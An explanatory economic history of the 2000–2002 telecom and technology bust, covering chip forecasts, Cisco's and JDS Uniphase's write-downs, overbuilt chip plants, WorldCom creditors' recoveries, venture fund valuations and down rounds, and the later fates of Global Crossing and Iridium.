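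Independent forecasters made much the same mistake as the SIA, whose forecasts a McGraw-Hill magazine article (2004) described as historically too bullish. A trade association's interest in good news therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In June 2001 Semico Research expected chip sales to fall 12% that year and rise 25% the next. Gartner, the gloomiest of the forecasters that The Register compared, expected a fall of 17%, about half of what happened. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which collects the industry's sales data, forecast a fall of 13.5% that spring. In October it changed this to 32%, according to The Register's *World chip sales down 32% during 2001* (2001), and predicted growth of 2.6% for 2002, which was close. So the forecasters predicted the market well enough once it had stopped falling, but they missed the downturn, when investors and plant managers most needed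 a forecast.

### Cisco's unsold stock

Cisco Systems sold about 80% of routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001). Its customers included carriers, dot-coms and ordinary companies with office networks. For much of 2000 it could not get enough parts, and some customers waited months for delivery. Cisco responded by stockpiling components with long delivery times and committing itself to buy more, according to its annual report filed with the SEC. The business magazine strategy+business reported that Cisco's stock of raw parts grew by more than 300% between the third and fourth quarters of 2000.

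By then customers had begun to cut back. In November 2000 Cisco's bookings, the value of its new orders, were more than 70% higher than a year earlier. Within a few months they were 30% lower, its chief executive, John Chambers, said when the company published its results for the quarter to April (Cisco, 2001). Sales in that quarter fell to $4.7 billion, from $6.7 billion in the previous one, and the company lost $2.69 billion.

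Most of that loss was a write-down of inventory. On 16 April Cisco (2001) had announced 8,500 job cuts and a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. Its finance chief said the company had kept adding inventory and capacity because demand in 2000 had constantly exceeded its expectations. In the same announcement, Cisco kept its long-term forecast of 30–50% annual growth for its part of the industry.

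The final charge was $2.25 billion, more than the $1.9 billion of inventory Cisco still had on its books at the end of April, because it also covered parts that Cisco had promised to buy but not yet received. By late July Cisco had used $329 million of the charge to settle with suppliers, scrapped $105 million of inventory and sold $89 million. It also found a use for $49 million of parts it had written off. In the July quarter it reversed $187 million of the charge, mainly because suppliers settled for less than it had set aside. The reversal added to that quarter's profit, so a large write-down can make later results look better. Cisco's sales for the financial year still rose 18%, to $22.3 billion, so the company would have looked healthy from annual revenue alone.

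It is hard to say how much of the collapse came from double ordering. Ian Bell, a former Cisco manager, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers were "double- and triple-ordering" to get products on time, and that when those orders stopped, "they stopped hard". Bell left Cisco in 1999, so his account is better evidence that customers had this habit than of what they did at the peak. The strongest evidence comes from the equipment makers' suppliers. Solectron, a contract manufacturer that assembled equipment for Cisco, Ericsson and Lucent, could compare its customers' forecasts. According to *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*, a 2001 BusinessWeek article reprinted by DQIndia, Solectron officials said they could tell in the autumn of 2000 that the forecasts could not all come true. Their customers told them to keep producing and promised to pay for any excess. Solectron ended up with $4.7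 billion of inventory.

As early as July 2000, a column in the electronics trade publication I-Connect007 argued that March orders for printed circuit boards had run well above real demand for electronic equipment because buyers wanted to reserve factory capacity. Some suppliers were quoting delivery dates in the following year. A Gartner analyst told CFO that manufacturers would overstate their needs to move up the queue, and might ask for 200% more than they thought they needed.

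MHL News' *Invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts* describes a model by Erica Plambeck of Stanford and Mor Armony of New York University in which one manufacturer sells through two distributors. A customer who finds one distributor out of stock may order from both and cancel the duplicate when the first delivery arrives. A manufacturer that does not know about the duplicates counts them as real demand. It also counts each cancellation as a sale lost to slow delivery, and concludes that customers are less patient than they are. Both errors give it a reason to build more capacity, the second because it expects delays to lose sales. In one worked example, the manufacturer ends up with 20% more capacity than it should have.

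Plambeck thought Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if its managers had recognised the duplicate orders, but also called the model stylised and "not very realistic". The model shows that the mistake is easy to make, but it cannot show how many of Cisco's orders were duplicates. Chambers blamed the economy and cuts in capital spending. Customers did cut spending, but the cuts look too small to turn 70% growth into a 30% decline in a few months, so stockpiles and duplicate orders probably caused much of the rest of the swing.

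Other companies had the same trouble on a smaller scale. CFO listed inventory write-downs of $270 million at the chipmaker Agere, $260 million at Micron and $115 million at Altera. Altera, which sold mainly to communications companies, had grown by about 65% in 2000. Part of its difficulty was the time chips took to reach customers. A 1999 study of large American chipmakers found that a chip took 117 days on average to get from the factory to the customer, so a company that stopped production the day its orders fell would still have had about four months of chips on the way.

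### An optical supplier two steps down

JDS Uniphase made lasers, amplifiers and filters that equipment makers built into fibre-optic systems for carriers. Its orders therefore depended on both equipment makers and carriers, and both were running down their inventories. Its sales fell 69%, from $925 million in the last quarter of 2000 to $286 million a year later, according to a quarterly filing by JDS Uniphase (2002).

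JDS Uniphase's managers could not forecast sales even one quarter ahead. On 14 June 2001 they predicted sales of $450 million for the quarter beginning in July. Some weeks later they withdrew the forecast, as Lightwave's *Big blow for JDS Uniphase* (2001) reported, and declined to give another. Sales that quarter were $329 million, 45% less than in the one before. On a call with investors that October, JDS Uniphase (2001) reported further cancellations and said that customers who were still ordering wanted either quick delivery for a particular installation or parts for new designs. None were placing regular production orders to refill their stockrooms. In the invented example, this is the stage when the buyer uses up its 30 spare units.

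JDS Uniphase cut its workforce from 29,000 to fewer than 13,000 by October 2001 and to 9,000 by July 2002. Sales in the quarter to June 2002 were $222 million, according to Lightwave's *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%* (2002), including about $21 million in fees that customers paid to get out of their contracts.

### Factories that opened too late

Chipmakers can change their production plans in weeks, but a new plant takes years to build. The Korean company Dongbu, for example, was clearing ground in 2001 for a plant it hoped to open in 2003 or early 2004. Plants that companies ordered in 1999 and 2000, when they could not meet demand, therefore opened in 2001, when their existing plants had spare capacity.

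Toolmakers' deliveries lagged behind their orders. SEMI, their trade association, counted worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment of $25.5 billion in 1999 and $47.7 billion in 2000. *Semi mfg equipment shipments hit $11.2 billion* (Machine Design, 2001) reported that deliveries in the first quarter of 2001 were still 10.9% higher than a year earlier, although new orders had dropped by half. Sales for the whole of 2001 fell 41% to $28.1 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). Taiwan, where contract chipmakers had led the building of new plants, cut its purchases by 65%. Wang (2002), in *SEMI*, reported that worldwide sales in 2002 were heading for $18.9 billion, 60% below the 2000 peak. Chip sales had stopped falling by then, but chipmakers had so much idle plant that they could serve a stable or even growing market with few new machines.

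Chip equipment makers' forecasts were no better than those for chips. In SEMI's survey at the end of 2001, members expected sales of $28.7 billion in 2002, $37 billion in 2003 and nearly $46 billion in 2004, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI forecast shows equipment industry anticipates 38% decline in FY01* (2001). Their forecast for 2002 was about 50% too high.

The Federal Reserve's measure of American chipmaking capacity grew by 54% in 2000 and by another 17% in 2001, during the worst slump the industry had known. The measure counts better chips as more output, so this does not necessarily mean that the number of factories grew by half. *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (Corrado, Gilbert and Morin, 2002) reports that in the Fed's wider high-tech group, which also includes computers and communications equipment, output fell by 15.9% in 2001 while capacity rose by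 12.9%. The share of capacity in use fell from 81.2% to 60.5%. If companies had added no capacity, the same fall in output would have left about 68% in use. Capacity added during the slump therefore accounts for more than a third of the drop.

Foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, had the emptiest plants. *Slow business doesn't discourage Asia's silicon foundries* (Burggraaf, 2001) reports that in 2000 customers had booked foundry capacity years ahead. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, expanded its capacity from 1.8 million wafers in 1999 to 3.4 million in 2000 and planned 4.4 million for 2001. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant makes a batch of chips. Large chipmakers with their own factories had sent their overflow work to foundries, and some took it back when their own lines emptied. Burggraaf (2002) reports that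 TSMC ran at 107% of its rated capacity in the third quarter of 2000 and at 41% a year later. In that later quarter, its Taiwanese rival UMC ran at 36%, Chartered in Singapore at 22%, and Silterra, a Malaysian newcomer that had finished installing its machines as the slump began, at 15%.

Even so, the foundries went on building. TSMC kept its 2001 capital budget at $2.2 billion. UMC began to close about a third of its capacity for 200-millimetre wafers but continued with its plants for 300-millimetre wafers, which have more than twice the area and so yield cheaper chips. The foundries had reason to keep investing. At the end of 2001 TSMC's most advanced lines were about 80% full, while the company as a whole was running at around 45% of capacity. Much of the idle plant was of an older generation, and some of its customers would never return to it. A foundry that stopped investing would have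 had no modern capacity to sell when orders recovered.

But the same reasoning applied to every foundry, and when they all acted on it, they added to a surplus that was already holding prices down. Companies had also seen little danger in expanding together during the boom years. Chartered planned to double its capacity between 1999 and 2001, and UMC planned a 76% increase, while Design & Reuse's *Foundry expansions not expected to cause capacity glut* (2000) included the reassurance that chipmakers with their own factories were not building a glut of new ones. Closing old plants is slower than opening new ones. After a downturn began in 1996, chipmakers waited until 1998 to start shutting factories, the consultant Dan Hutcheson told Design & Reuse (2001).

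### Back to the level of 2000

Chip sales passed their 2000 level in 2004, when they reached $213 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Global semiconductor sales hit record $213 B in 2004* (2005). The SIA was now too cautious, forecasting $195 billion at the start of the year and raising that to $214 billion only in June, according to The Register's *SIA* (2004).

Network equipment had been the main source of growth in 2000, but the first signs of recovery, at the end of 2001, came mainly from mobile phones and personal computers. The SIA credited the record in 2004 to a very broad range of products. Chipmakers could sell to whichever market grew next, unlike a company that made only parts for long-distance fibre. By early 2004 the industry was using 94% of its factory capacity, according to InternetNews' *Chip Sales Show Staying Power in 2004* (2004).

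## The markdowns of 2000–2002

By November 2000, telecom shares had been falling for eight months, but Cisco's new orders were still more than 70% above the previous year's. Shareholders saw their losses first, because the market repriced their holdings every trading day. Companies recorded their losses a year or two later, and WorldCom's lenders learned only in 2003 how much they would get back. Venture funds began to report losses in late 2000, but their investors waited most of a decade to learn how much they had lost.

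### Share prices

Couper and colleagues date the start of the telecom bust to 2000. Nasdaq's index of telecom shares fell 89%, from 1,230 in March of that year to 136 in May 2003. Over the same period, the Nasdaq Composite, which covers all the shares listed on the exchange, fell about 70%, from a peak just above 5,000 to around 1,500.

Debt probably accounts for part of the gap, because it magnifies the fall in a company's shares. If debt made up a fifth of a telecom company's enterprise value at the peak, an 89% fall in its shares would mean only a 71% fall in the value of the whole business, counting the debt at face value, which is close to the Composite's fall. Many telecom bonds traded far below face value, so the businesses had lost more than this calculation suggests.

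Worldwide, Noam puts the fall in telecom share values at $4 trillion, though much of that was paper gains.

### Goodwill at last year's prices

When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the combined value of the things it can list separately, such as buildings, patents and cash. The buyer records the excess as an asset called goodwill. If the acquired business later proves to be worth less, the buyer has to write the goodwill down.

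JDS Uniphase, the maker of fibre-optic parts whose sales fell by 69% in a year, had grown by buying other companies. Its three biggest acquisitions were OCLI, E-TEK and SDL, worth $2.6 billion, $15 billion and $41.5 billion when it announced the deals, according to Compound Semiconductor's *JDS Uniphase takes a big bath*. It paid with its own shares. Light Reading's *JDSU's Acquisition Hangover* (2001) reported that the company announced the SDL purchase on 10 July 2000, completed it on 13 February 2001, and recorded most of its $56.2 billion of goodwill between those dates.

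The accounts used the price at the announcement, but the market had collapsed by the time the deal closed. A company spokesman told Light Reading that the problem was the difference between "where the market was" on the two dates. Much of the goodwill was therefore already worth less than its stated value when it first appeared in the books.

JDS Uniphase warned in April 2001 that it might have to write off about $40 billion. It announced the first charges in late July, after three months of discussions with the SEC about how to account for the write-off. In September it added another $5.3 billion and said more would probably follow, because its market value had kept falling since June, according to *JDS Uniphase Schedules Additional Write Offs* (2001). Its write-offs for the financial year to June 2001 totaled $50.1 billion, more than fifteen times its sales of $3.2 billion.

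The charges came late partly because a company has to estimate what its acquisitions are worth, and the estimate depends on its own forecasts. JDS Uniphase projected five years of cash for the acquired businesses, with growth of 15–60% a year, and then assumed growth of 7% a year for ever. It discounted the cash at 13% a year in the March quarter and 14.5% in the June quarter. The standard formula for cash that grows for ever is

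value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a 13% discount rate, the long-run cash flows are worth 16.7 times next year's amount, and at 14.5% they are worth 13.3 times, so raising the rate by 1.5 percentage points cuts the long-run value by a fifth. The assumed growth rates mattered even more. JDS Uniphase's sales in the following year were about a third of their 2001 level, so even the forecasts behind its $50 billion write-down were much too high.

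None of this cost JDS Uniphase any cash. An analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston compared the shares it had paid with to Monopoly money. Compound Semiconductor pointed out that the damage is hard to measure because JDS Uniphase's own shares were overvalued too. If the market had priced both JDS Uniphase and SDL at three times what they were worth, the exchange of shares could still have been fair. The people who lost money were those who held the shares while the price fell, before the write-down.

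As at Cisco, the write-down made later results look better without any change in the business. At the time, companies charged goodwill against profit over several years, as they do with equipment, and JDS Uniphase had charged $5.4 billion for its acquisitions in the year to June 2001. Writing off most of the goodwill reduced the yearly charge and so raised reported earnings.

AOL Time Warner took even longer. The internet company America Online announced its merger with the media group Time Warner in January 2000 and completed it a year later. In early 2002 the company said it would take a charge of $40–60 billion, which Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, explained as the fall in Time Warner's shares between the announcement and the closing. The charge came to $54.2 billion and was recorded more than a year after the merger closed. Out-Law News (2003) attributed the timing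 to a change in American accounting rules, under which companies stopped spreading the cost of goodwill over many years and began to test its value at least once a year.

In January 2003 AOL Time Warner announced another charge, of $45.5 billion, for the last quarter of 2002. CNN/Money (2003) reported that $33.5 billion of it was for the America Online unit, $10.5 billion for cable television and $1.5 billion for music. The company lost $98.7 billion that year. Its shares had already fallen by 70% in the two years since the merger, so most of the charge did not surprise investors. The cable portion did, because the company was hoping to sell part of that business to the public. Write-downs in a slump mostly confirm losses already reflected in share prices, but they can still show which parts of a company have lost value.

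### Thirty-six cents on the dollar

A borrower whose business no longer earns enough to cover its interest can keep paying it for a while from cash raised earlier. Lenders therefore often learn the size of their loss only when that cash runs out, and then wait for a court to divide what is left.

WorldCom, the owner of UUNET, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. *MCI emerges from Chapter 11* puts the overstatement at $11 billion and calls it the largest accounting fraud in American corporate history. IT World Canada's *MCI emerges from bankruptcy protection* gives WorldCom's debts at the filing as $32.8 billion. Almost all of this was bonds, and only about $3 billion was bank loans, according to GlobalCapital's *Worldcom Bondholders Gear Up For Recovery Battle*.

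On 31 October 2003 a judge approved a plan that would pay most creditors 36 cents on the dollar, the Taipei Times (2003) reported. At that rate, the loss on all the debt would be about $21 billion. Most bondholders received new shares and bonds in the reorganised company, which had taken the name MCI. The 36 cents was therefore an estimate of those securities' value, and bondholders who kept them still risked further losses.

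Creditors could also fight for a larger share. InternetNews' *MCI in Deal with Dissident Creditors* reported that one group of bondholders, whom the original plan had offered nothing, held out and settled for about 45 cents on the dollar. Others had sold before the final payment was certain. GlobalCapital's *MCI Sparks Market* reported that WorldCom's bank debt traded at 29–32 cents during that period. A bank that sold at 30 cents gave up the chance of a larger recovery in return for certainty, and the buyer stood to gain 20% if the plan paid 36 cents.

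Because of the fraud, WorldCom's case is an imperfect measure of what overbuilding costs lenders. False accounts persuaded lenders to lend more than they otherwise would have, which should have lowered the share of their money they recovered. But WorldCom also had a working business and kept all of its largest corporate customers through the bankruptcy, which should have raised that share.

Lenders to companies with new networks and few customers seem to have done much worse. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. ST Telemedia, a Singapore company, then paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, which valued all of the new shares at about $400 million, or 3% of Global Crossing's debts. Creditors also received some cash and new notes, so they recovered more than 3%, but far less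 than 36%.

Prices for other networks were similarly low. Caslon Analytics cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers between 2000 and 2004 for $4 billion, or about 13 cents on the dollar. The best bid for NETtel's assets would have covered a similar share of its credit line from Nortel, 14 cents on the dollar. Sale prices differ from lenders' recovery rates, since shareholders had paid for part of these networks and would have lost their money first. Even so, a lender who had financed two-thirds of a network that sold for 13% of its cost would have recovered only about a fifth of the loan.

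### A gain of 37.6% in the year of the crash

While telecom shares were collapsing, venture funds reported one of their best years. Venture Economics, a research firm that collects the funds' results, calculated that they gained 37.6% in 2000. Buyouts Insider's *US venture quarterly returns dip into the red* (2001) noted that only 1999, with a gain of 165.3%, and 1995 had been better since at least 1994. The funds had their first negative quarter since 1998 at the end of 2000, when they lost 6.3%, according to Venture Economics.

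A few months later it revised the loss to 13.4%, according to Buyouts Insider's *US market review* (2001). If the figures for the other three quarters did not change, the revision would cut the gain for 2000 from 37.6% to about 27%. The table compares the returns that Venture Economics reported for the funds and the Nasdaq Composite.

| Period | Venture funds | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2000, first estimate | −6.3% | −32.8% |
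| October–December 2000, revised | −13.4% | −32.8% |
| January–March 2001 | −8.9% | −25.5% |
| Year to March 2001 | −6.7% | −60.8% |

The loss of 6.7% was the venture industry's first over any twelve months. Venture funds owned young technology companies, many of which hoped to list on the Nasdaq, so it is hard to believe that their holdings had lost only a ninth as much as the Nasdaq. Buyouts Insider warned that most of the money behind the recent returns was still in companies the funds had not sold. The returns therefore depended heavily on interim valuations, which were the managers' own estimates of what those companies were worth.

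Funds' payouts to investors were a better warning than their valuations. Between the first and last quarters of 2000, the average fund's payouts fell by more than half, from $100 million to $47.5 million, while its stated value fell by only 9%, from $105 million to $96 million. The two can differ because payouts depend on actual sales, while managers can leave a valuation unchanged until something forces them to revise it.

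Funds that backed the youngest companies made the largest revisions. They first reported a loss of 4.8% for the last quarter of 2000, compared with 8.1% at funds that backed more mature companies. Later figures imply that the true losses were about 15% and 13%, respectively. Young companies are the hardest to value from public share prices, so the managers of these funds had the least evidence to work from and were the slowest to mark down their holdings.

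A fund manager's best evidence of a private company's value is usually the price investors paid in its latest financing round. When companies stop raising money, these prices become out of date. The *2002 Venture Capital Report* (2003), by the Boston law firm Hale and Dorr, counts 6,101 venture financings in the United States in 2000, 3,034 in 2001 and 2,056 in 2002. A company that raised two years' worth of cash in early 2000 could reach 2002 without a new price. Changes in public prices typically reach private valuations over the next several quarters, according to *Are Venture Returns About to Cycle?* by Cambridge Associates, a firm that advises endowments and pension funds.

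Venture funds lost another 23.3% in 2002. PLANSPONSOR's *Venture Capital Funds See Red For Eighth Straight Quarter* reported that funds for young companies lost the most, 27.6%, and those for mature companies lost the least, 15.7%. The markdowns reported for the youngest companies had earlier been the smallest.

### Arguments between funds and their investors

The slow markdowns came at a bad time for investors in venture funds. Dinneen (2002), in *Aftermath of the Venture Capital Bubble*, a comment for clients of Cambridge Associates, estimated that investors put over $153 billion into venture funds in 1999 and 2000, more than in all the previous years since 1946 combined. Funds had not yet invested about $41 billion, though other estimates ranged from $35 billion to $75 billion.

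Investors were paying fees on this idle money, often at higher rates than the usual 2% a year and 20% of profits. At the boom-time rate of 2.5%, a $1 billion fund collects $250 million over ten years. Some managers also took 25% or even 30% of profits. Dinneen reports that some firms could collect fees from three or four funds at once.

Investors also complained that different funds put different values on the same company. This mattered to endowments, which use these valuations to decide how much they can spend each year. Cambridge Associates had the audited accounts of almost 900 venture funds, with stakes in over 25,000 companies. It compared the values that different managers reported for the same companies and found no significant differences. Deloitte & Touche surveyed 150 venture capitalists and found that they used very similar valuation methods. Dinneen concluded that the complaints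 were probably about timing, since some managers cut their valuations a quarter or two before others.

Agreement between funds shows that managers weren't inventing numbers, but it is not evidence that the numbers were close to what a buyer would pay, which mattered most. If every fund holds a company at the price of its last financing round, the funds will agree, but they can all be wrong.

A few firms made concessions to investors. Two cut the size of their latest funds, by 20% and 25%, and a third was planning to shrink a fund of more than $1 billion. One firm cut its fees by a quarter and told investors that it might not call for a fifth or more of the money they had promised. Another offered to split a billion-dollar fund in two and charge no fees on the second half until it began investing. Dinneen saw only limited evidence of a wider change, and investors had little power to force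 one. They could refuse to pay what they had promised and accept a heavy penalty, sue with little hope of winning, or sell their stake at a discount. Any of these could cost them a place in the manager's next fund.

### Down rounds

When a start-up eventually needed money, new investors set a new price. In a down round, a private company sells shares for less than in its previous financing round.

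A fund pays $50 million for 25% of a start-up, which values the whole company at $200 million. Two years later the company needs more money, and a new investor agrees to supply it at a price that values the existing shares at $80 million. The fund's 25% stake is now worth $20 million, so the fund has to record a markdown of 60%. The company may have been losing value for most of those two years, but the whole fall appears in one quarter's accounts.

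The markdown may overstate what the investor will lose. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold. If the preference equals the amount invested and someone buys the company for $80 million, the first investor still gets the full $50 million back. If the company goes public instead, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares, and the stake is worth only its percentage of the company's value.

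New investors in a slump often insist on being paid first. In the example, a new investor with that right gets $20 million of the $80 million sale price, and the first investor gets $50 million. The founders and staff own about 60% of the shares but get only the remaining $10 million. If the new investor has negotiated to get back twice their money, they and the first investor take $40 million each, and the founders and staff get nothing. Hale and Dorr warned that in many companies these claims had come to exceed the value of the business, which made it hard to keep the people who ran it.

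Investors also asked for participating preferred shares, which return the investment and then pay a share of whatever is left. With these shares, and before any new money, the first investor would get $50 million plus a quarter of the remaining $30 million, or $57.5 million. According to VentureBlog's *Optimism Not Reflected In Q1 Financing Terms*, 77% of the San Francisco Bay Area financings that the law firm Fenwick & West tracked in early 2003 had this feature, up from 56% a year before.

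Another 83% gave earlier investors weighted-average protection against dilution, which lets them convert their preferred shares into more ordinary shares after a down round. Suppose the start-up has 100 million shares, so that the first investor bought 25 million at $2 each. The new investor pays 80 cents and gets 25 million shares for their $20 million. The old price would have bought only 10 million. The formula for the new conversion price is

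$2 × (100 + 10) ÷ (100 + 25) = $1.76

The first investor's $50 million now converts into 28.4 million shares instead of 25 million. Its stake in the company falls to about 22% rather than 20%, and most of the difference comes out of the founders' stake. Terms like these moved some of the loss from the funds to founders and employees, whose losses do not appear in any fund's accounts.

Down rounds were most common about three years after share prices peaked. In the first quarter of 2003, they made up 73% of the Bay Area financings that Fenwick & West tracked. The share was 56% for second rounds, 100% for fourth rounds, and 87% for fifth and later rounds. The Nasdaq Composite had reached its low in October 2002, so private prices were still falling after public ones had started to recover. Fenwick & West's *Q107 VC Terms Survey Report* (2007) counts thirteen consecutive quarters in which up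 rounds outnumbered down rounds, so the streak began only in early 2004. Venture Insight's *venture capital and startups feel more* (2009) still gave 73% as the survey's highest figure in early 2009, when another slump had begun.

The survey covers one law firm's region and began only in 2002, so it does not show how common down rounds were in 2001. It also leaves out companies that could not raise money at any price. Those companies were probably in worse shape than the ones that accepted a down round, so the true share of start-ups that lost value was probably higher than the survey shows.

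In Hale and Dorr's national figures, the median value that investors put on a start-up before adding their money was $24.5 million in 2000, $15.2 million in 2001 and $10.5 million in 2002. It was just under $9 million in the first half of 2003, and $9.9 million for the whole year according to WilmerHale, the firm that Hale and Dorr became after a merger. The fall from 2000 to the low point was about 63%, close to the Composite's.

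The median valuation fell by more than half, and valuations of comparable companies probably fell further. First-time financings, which are usually for the smallest and cheapest companies, dropped from 55% of all deals in 2000 to 30% in 2002. This shift towards older companies should have raised the median.

Selling a company had also become much harder. In 2000, 200 venture-backed companies went public, but only 21 did in 2001 and 19 in 2002. Buyers still acquired 325 in 2002, more than in 1999, but the average price was $29.8 million, compared with $192.2 million in 1999–2000 and $76.9 million in 1995–1998. At such prices, a liquidation preference gives much less protection. In the hypothetical example, a $30 million sale would pay the new investor $20 million and leave the first investor $10 million of the original $50 million.

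### What the funds paid back

A venture fund's final result is its total value multiple, which is the cash it has paid out plus the stated value of its remaining holdings, divided by the money its investors put in. Analysts group funds by vintage year, the year they began. The table compares Venture Economics' figures for each group after three years, as reported by PLANSPONSOR, with those Cambridge Associates published for September 2009. All figures are multiples of the money paid in, and each three-year total is the sum of the cash paid out and the stated value of the remaining holdings.

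| Vintage year | Paid out at three years | Still held | Total | Paid out by September 2009 | Still held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.12 | 3.92 | 5.04 | 4.70 | 0.09 | 4.79 |
| 1998 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.76 | 1.29 | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| 1999 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 2000 | – | – | – | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

The 1996 funds did so well because they sold during the boom. By the end of 2000 they had paid out 3.61 times what their investors had put in. The 1998 funds reported an annual return of 78.8% at that point, but they had paid out only 55 cents for each dollar invested. The rest of the return was the managers' estimate of what their unsold companies were worth. Nine years later the 1998 funds' total was 1.46 times what investors had put in.

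The figures for 1999 moved in the opposite direction. At three years those funds had a total of 0.63, but they eventually paid out that much in cash and still held another 0.26. The two sets of figures come from different samples of funds, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. Managers seem to have been much too slow to cut their valuations in 2000 and 2001, and eventually, if anything, to have cut the 1999 group too far. Some of the recovery also came from money the funds had not yet spent at three years and could invest at the low prices of 2002 and 2003.

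Buying cheaply was not enough for a profit. The 2000 funds had even more money left to spend after prices fell, but nine years later their total value was still below cost. Funds that began in 2001, 2002 and 2003 had total values of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.11 times cost. All of them still needed buyers for their companies, and the market for flotations was still far below its earlier level.

Long-run averages hid the damage for years. Cambridge Associates' ten-year return for venture funds was 40.2% a year in September 2008, when the window still included the gains of 1999. It fell to 14.3% by June 2009 and 8.4% by September 2009, although the funds had made a small gain that quarter. Mark Heesen, president of the funds' trade association, said the industry had taken a full decade to feel the whole effect of the crash. Cambridge Associates later wrote, using data to the end of 2021, that the 1999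 group had still not returned its cost.

The Nasdaq Composite returned −2.5% a year over the same ten years, to September 2009, so a dollar invested at the start had become about 78 cents, less than the 89 cents for the 1999 venture funds. The comparison slightly favors the funds, because they collected their investors' money over several years and could invest some of it after the crash.

Results also varied widely around the averages. *Returns for brand-name VC funds* (Primack, 2012) reports the end-2011 results of an investor that had put money into 45 funds raised between 1999 and 2002. Its portfolio stood about 5% below cost. Among the 21 venture funds Primack names, total value ranged from 21% of the money paid in, at a 1999 Softbank fund, to 246% at Crosslink Ventures IV, which began in 2001. Nine of the 21 were above cost, but only four had paid back more cash than their investors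 had supplied.

Venture funds account for a modest part of the losses, measured in money that investors paid in. If the 2009 multiples of 0.89 to 0.93 are applied to the $153 billion from 1999 and 2000, investors lost between $11 billion and $17 billion, less than the roughly $21 billion that WorldCom's creditors lost. That calculation assumes that the managers' 2009 valuations were accurate. If the companies the funds still held had proved worthless, the loss would have been between $57 billion and $81 billion.

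## What survived the crash of 2000–2002

Most of the big cable systems built in the boom kept carrying traffic after their owners went bankrupt, and new owners bought them for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. The largest equipment suppliers also survived, but people who bought their shares at the peak often waited decades to get their money back. Some companies that rented capacity on the networks eventually became worth far more than the companies that built them.

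### Global Crossing

The financier Gary Winnick founded Global Crossing in 1997 to lay fibre-optic cables under the oceans. In 2002 its network connected more than 200 cities in 27 countries. Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002) puts the cost of building it at $7 billion, and Caslon at $10 billion. At its peak, the company's market value was about $50 billion. In the year or so before the company failed, its chief executive, Tom Casey, said "our core network is finished and our business is fully funded", according to a company statement.

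Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and ST Telemedia, offered $750 million for 79% of the reorganised business, which valued all of its new shares at about $950 million. Creditors rejected the offer as too low. In August they accepted $250 million from the same two companies for 61.5%, which valued the shares at about $400 million, less than half the earlier figure.

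The Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price* reported that banks would get $300 million in cash and 6% of the shares, while other creditors would share a 32.5% stake and $25 million of new debt. At the buyers' price, that stake and debt were worth about $157 million, or little more than 1% of everything the company owed. A dealer quoted in GlobalCapital's *Global Trades Up After Hutchison Bows-Out* said the bank debt would end up repaying roughly 23 cents on the dollar. Shareholders, whose stock had once traded above $62, got nothing. Winnick had already sold more than $575 million of shares.

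Hutchison pulled out, and ST Telemedia, which belonged to an arm of the Singapore government, took the whole 61.5% stake in Global Crossing. By 2011 Global Crossing was by most measures the third-largest part of the internet, according to *Internet's backbone fuses* (Woolley, 2011). Level 3's head had once told analysts that American fibre could not keep up with demand. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including $1.1 billion of net debt, according to Level 3's lawyers, Willkie (2011).

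That left about $1.9 billion for the shares, nearly five times their value in the 2002 deal. Part of the rise reflected new investment, because Global Crossing had since borrowed money and bought other carriers. The network was heavily used, but the company still lost $141 million in 2009. Even the 2011 price was less than half the lower estimate of what the network had cost to build.

Level 3 avoided bankruptcy, but its shares had fallen from over $100 in 2000 to less than $2 by the time it completed the purchase. It became part of CenturyLink, now called Lumen, in 2017. In 2023 Lumen sold its European business to the London company Colt for $1.8 billion. The sale included Lumen's transatlantic cables, according to Converge Digest's *Colt takes over Lumen's European networks*.

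Atlantic Crossing-1, Global Crossing's first cable, opened in May 1998 and has outlived its builder by more than a decade. According to Miller's *Happy Anniversary to the AC-1* (2018), the company said at the time that the first segment would double the capacity in service across the Atlantic. The FCC's *Actions Taken Under Cable Landing License Act* (2023) renewed the cable's licence until 2048 and recorded how much of its capacity had working equipment after 25 years. The route between New York and England was equipped to carry 4,600 gigabits a second out of a possible 5,600. Between New York and Germany the figure was 260 out of 4,000, and between Germany and the Netherlands it was 40 out of 4,000. The link from England to the Netherlands had no equipped capacity.

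### Iridium

The satellite phone network Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, before the general crash. Motorola had planned it in the 1980s for business travellers phoning home from abroad. When service began in November 1998, the phone was the size of a brick and cost $3,000, and calls cost $6 to $30 a minute. Ordinary mobile phones already worked in most of the places those travellers went.

Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium* describes how Iridium's 66 satellites were nearly destroyed. Craig McCaw, who had made a fortune in mobile phones, nearly bought the system for $600 million in the spring of 2000 but withdrew when share prices fell. Motorola then prepared to bring the satellites down. In December a group led by Dan Colussy, a retired airline executive, bought the system, which had cost $5–6 billion, for $25 million, less than half a cent on the dollar.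 Only $6.5 million of that was cash, according to Aviation Week's *Colussy-led group cleared to buy Iridium assets*.

The US Defense Department made the purchase of Iridium possible. It wanted a phone network that worked everywhere on Earth, and it signed a two-year contract worth $72 million, nearly three times the purchase price, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000). It also agreed to protect Motorola against claims if a satellite fell on someone.

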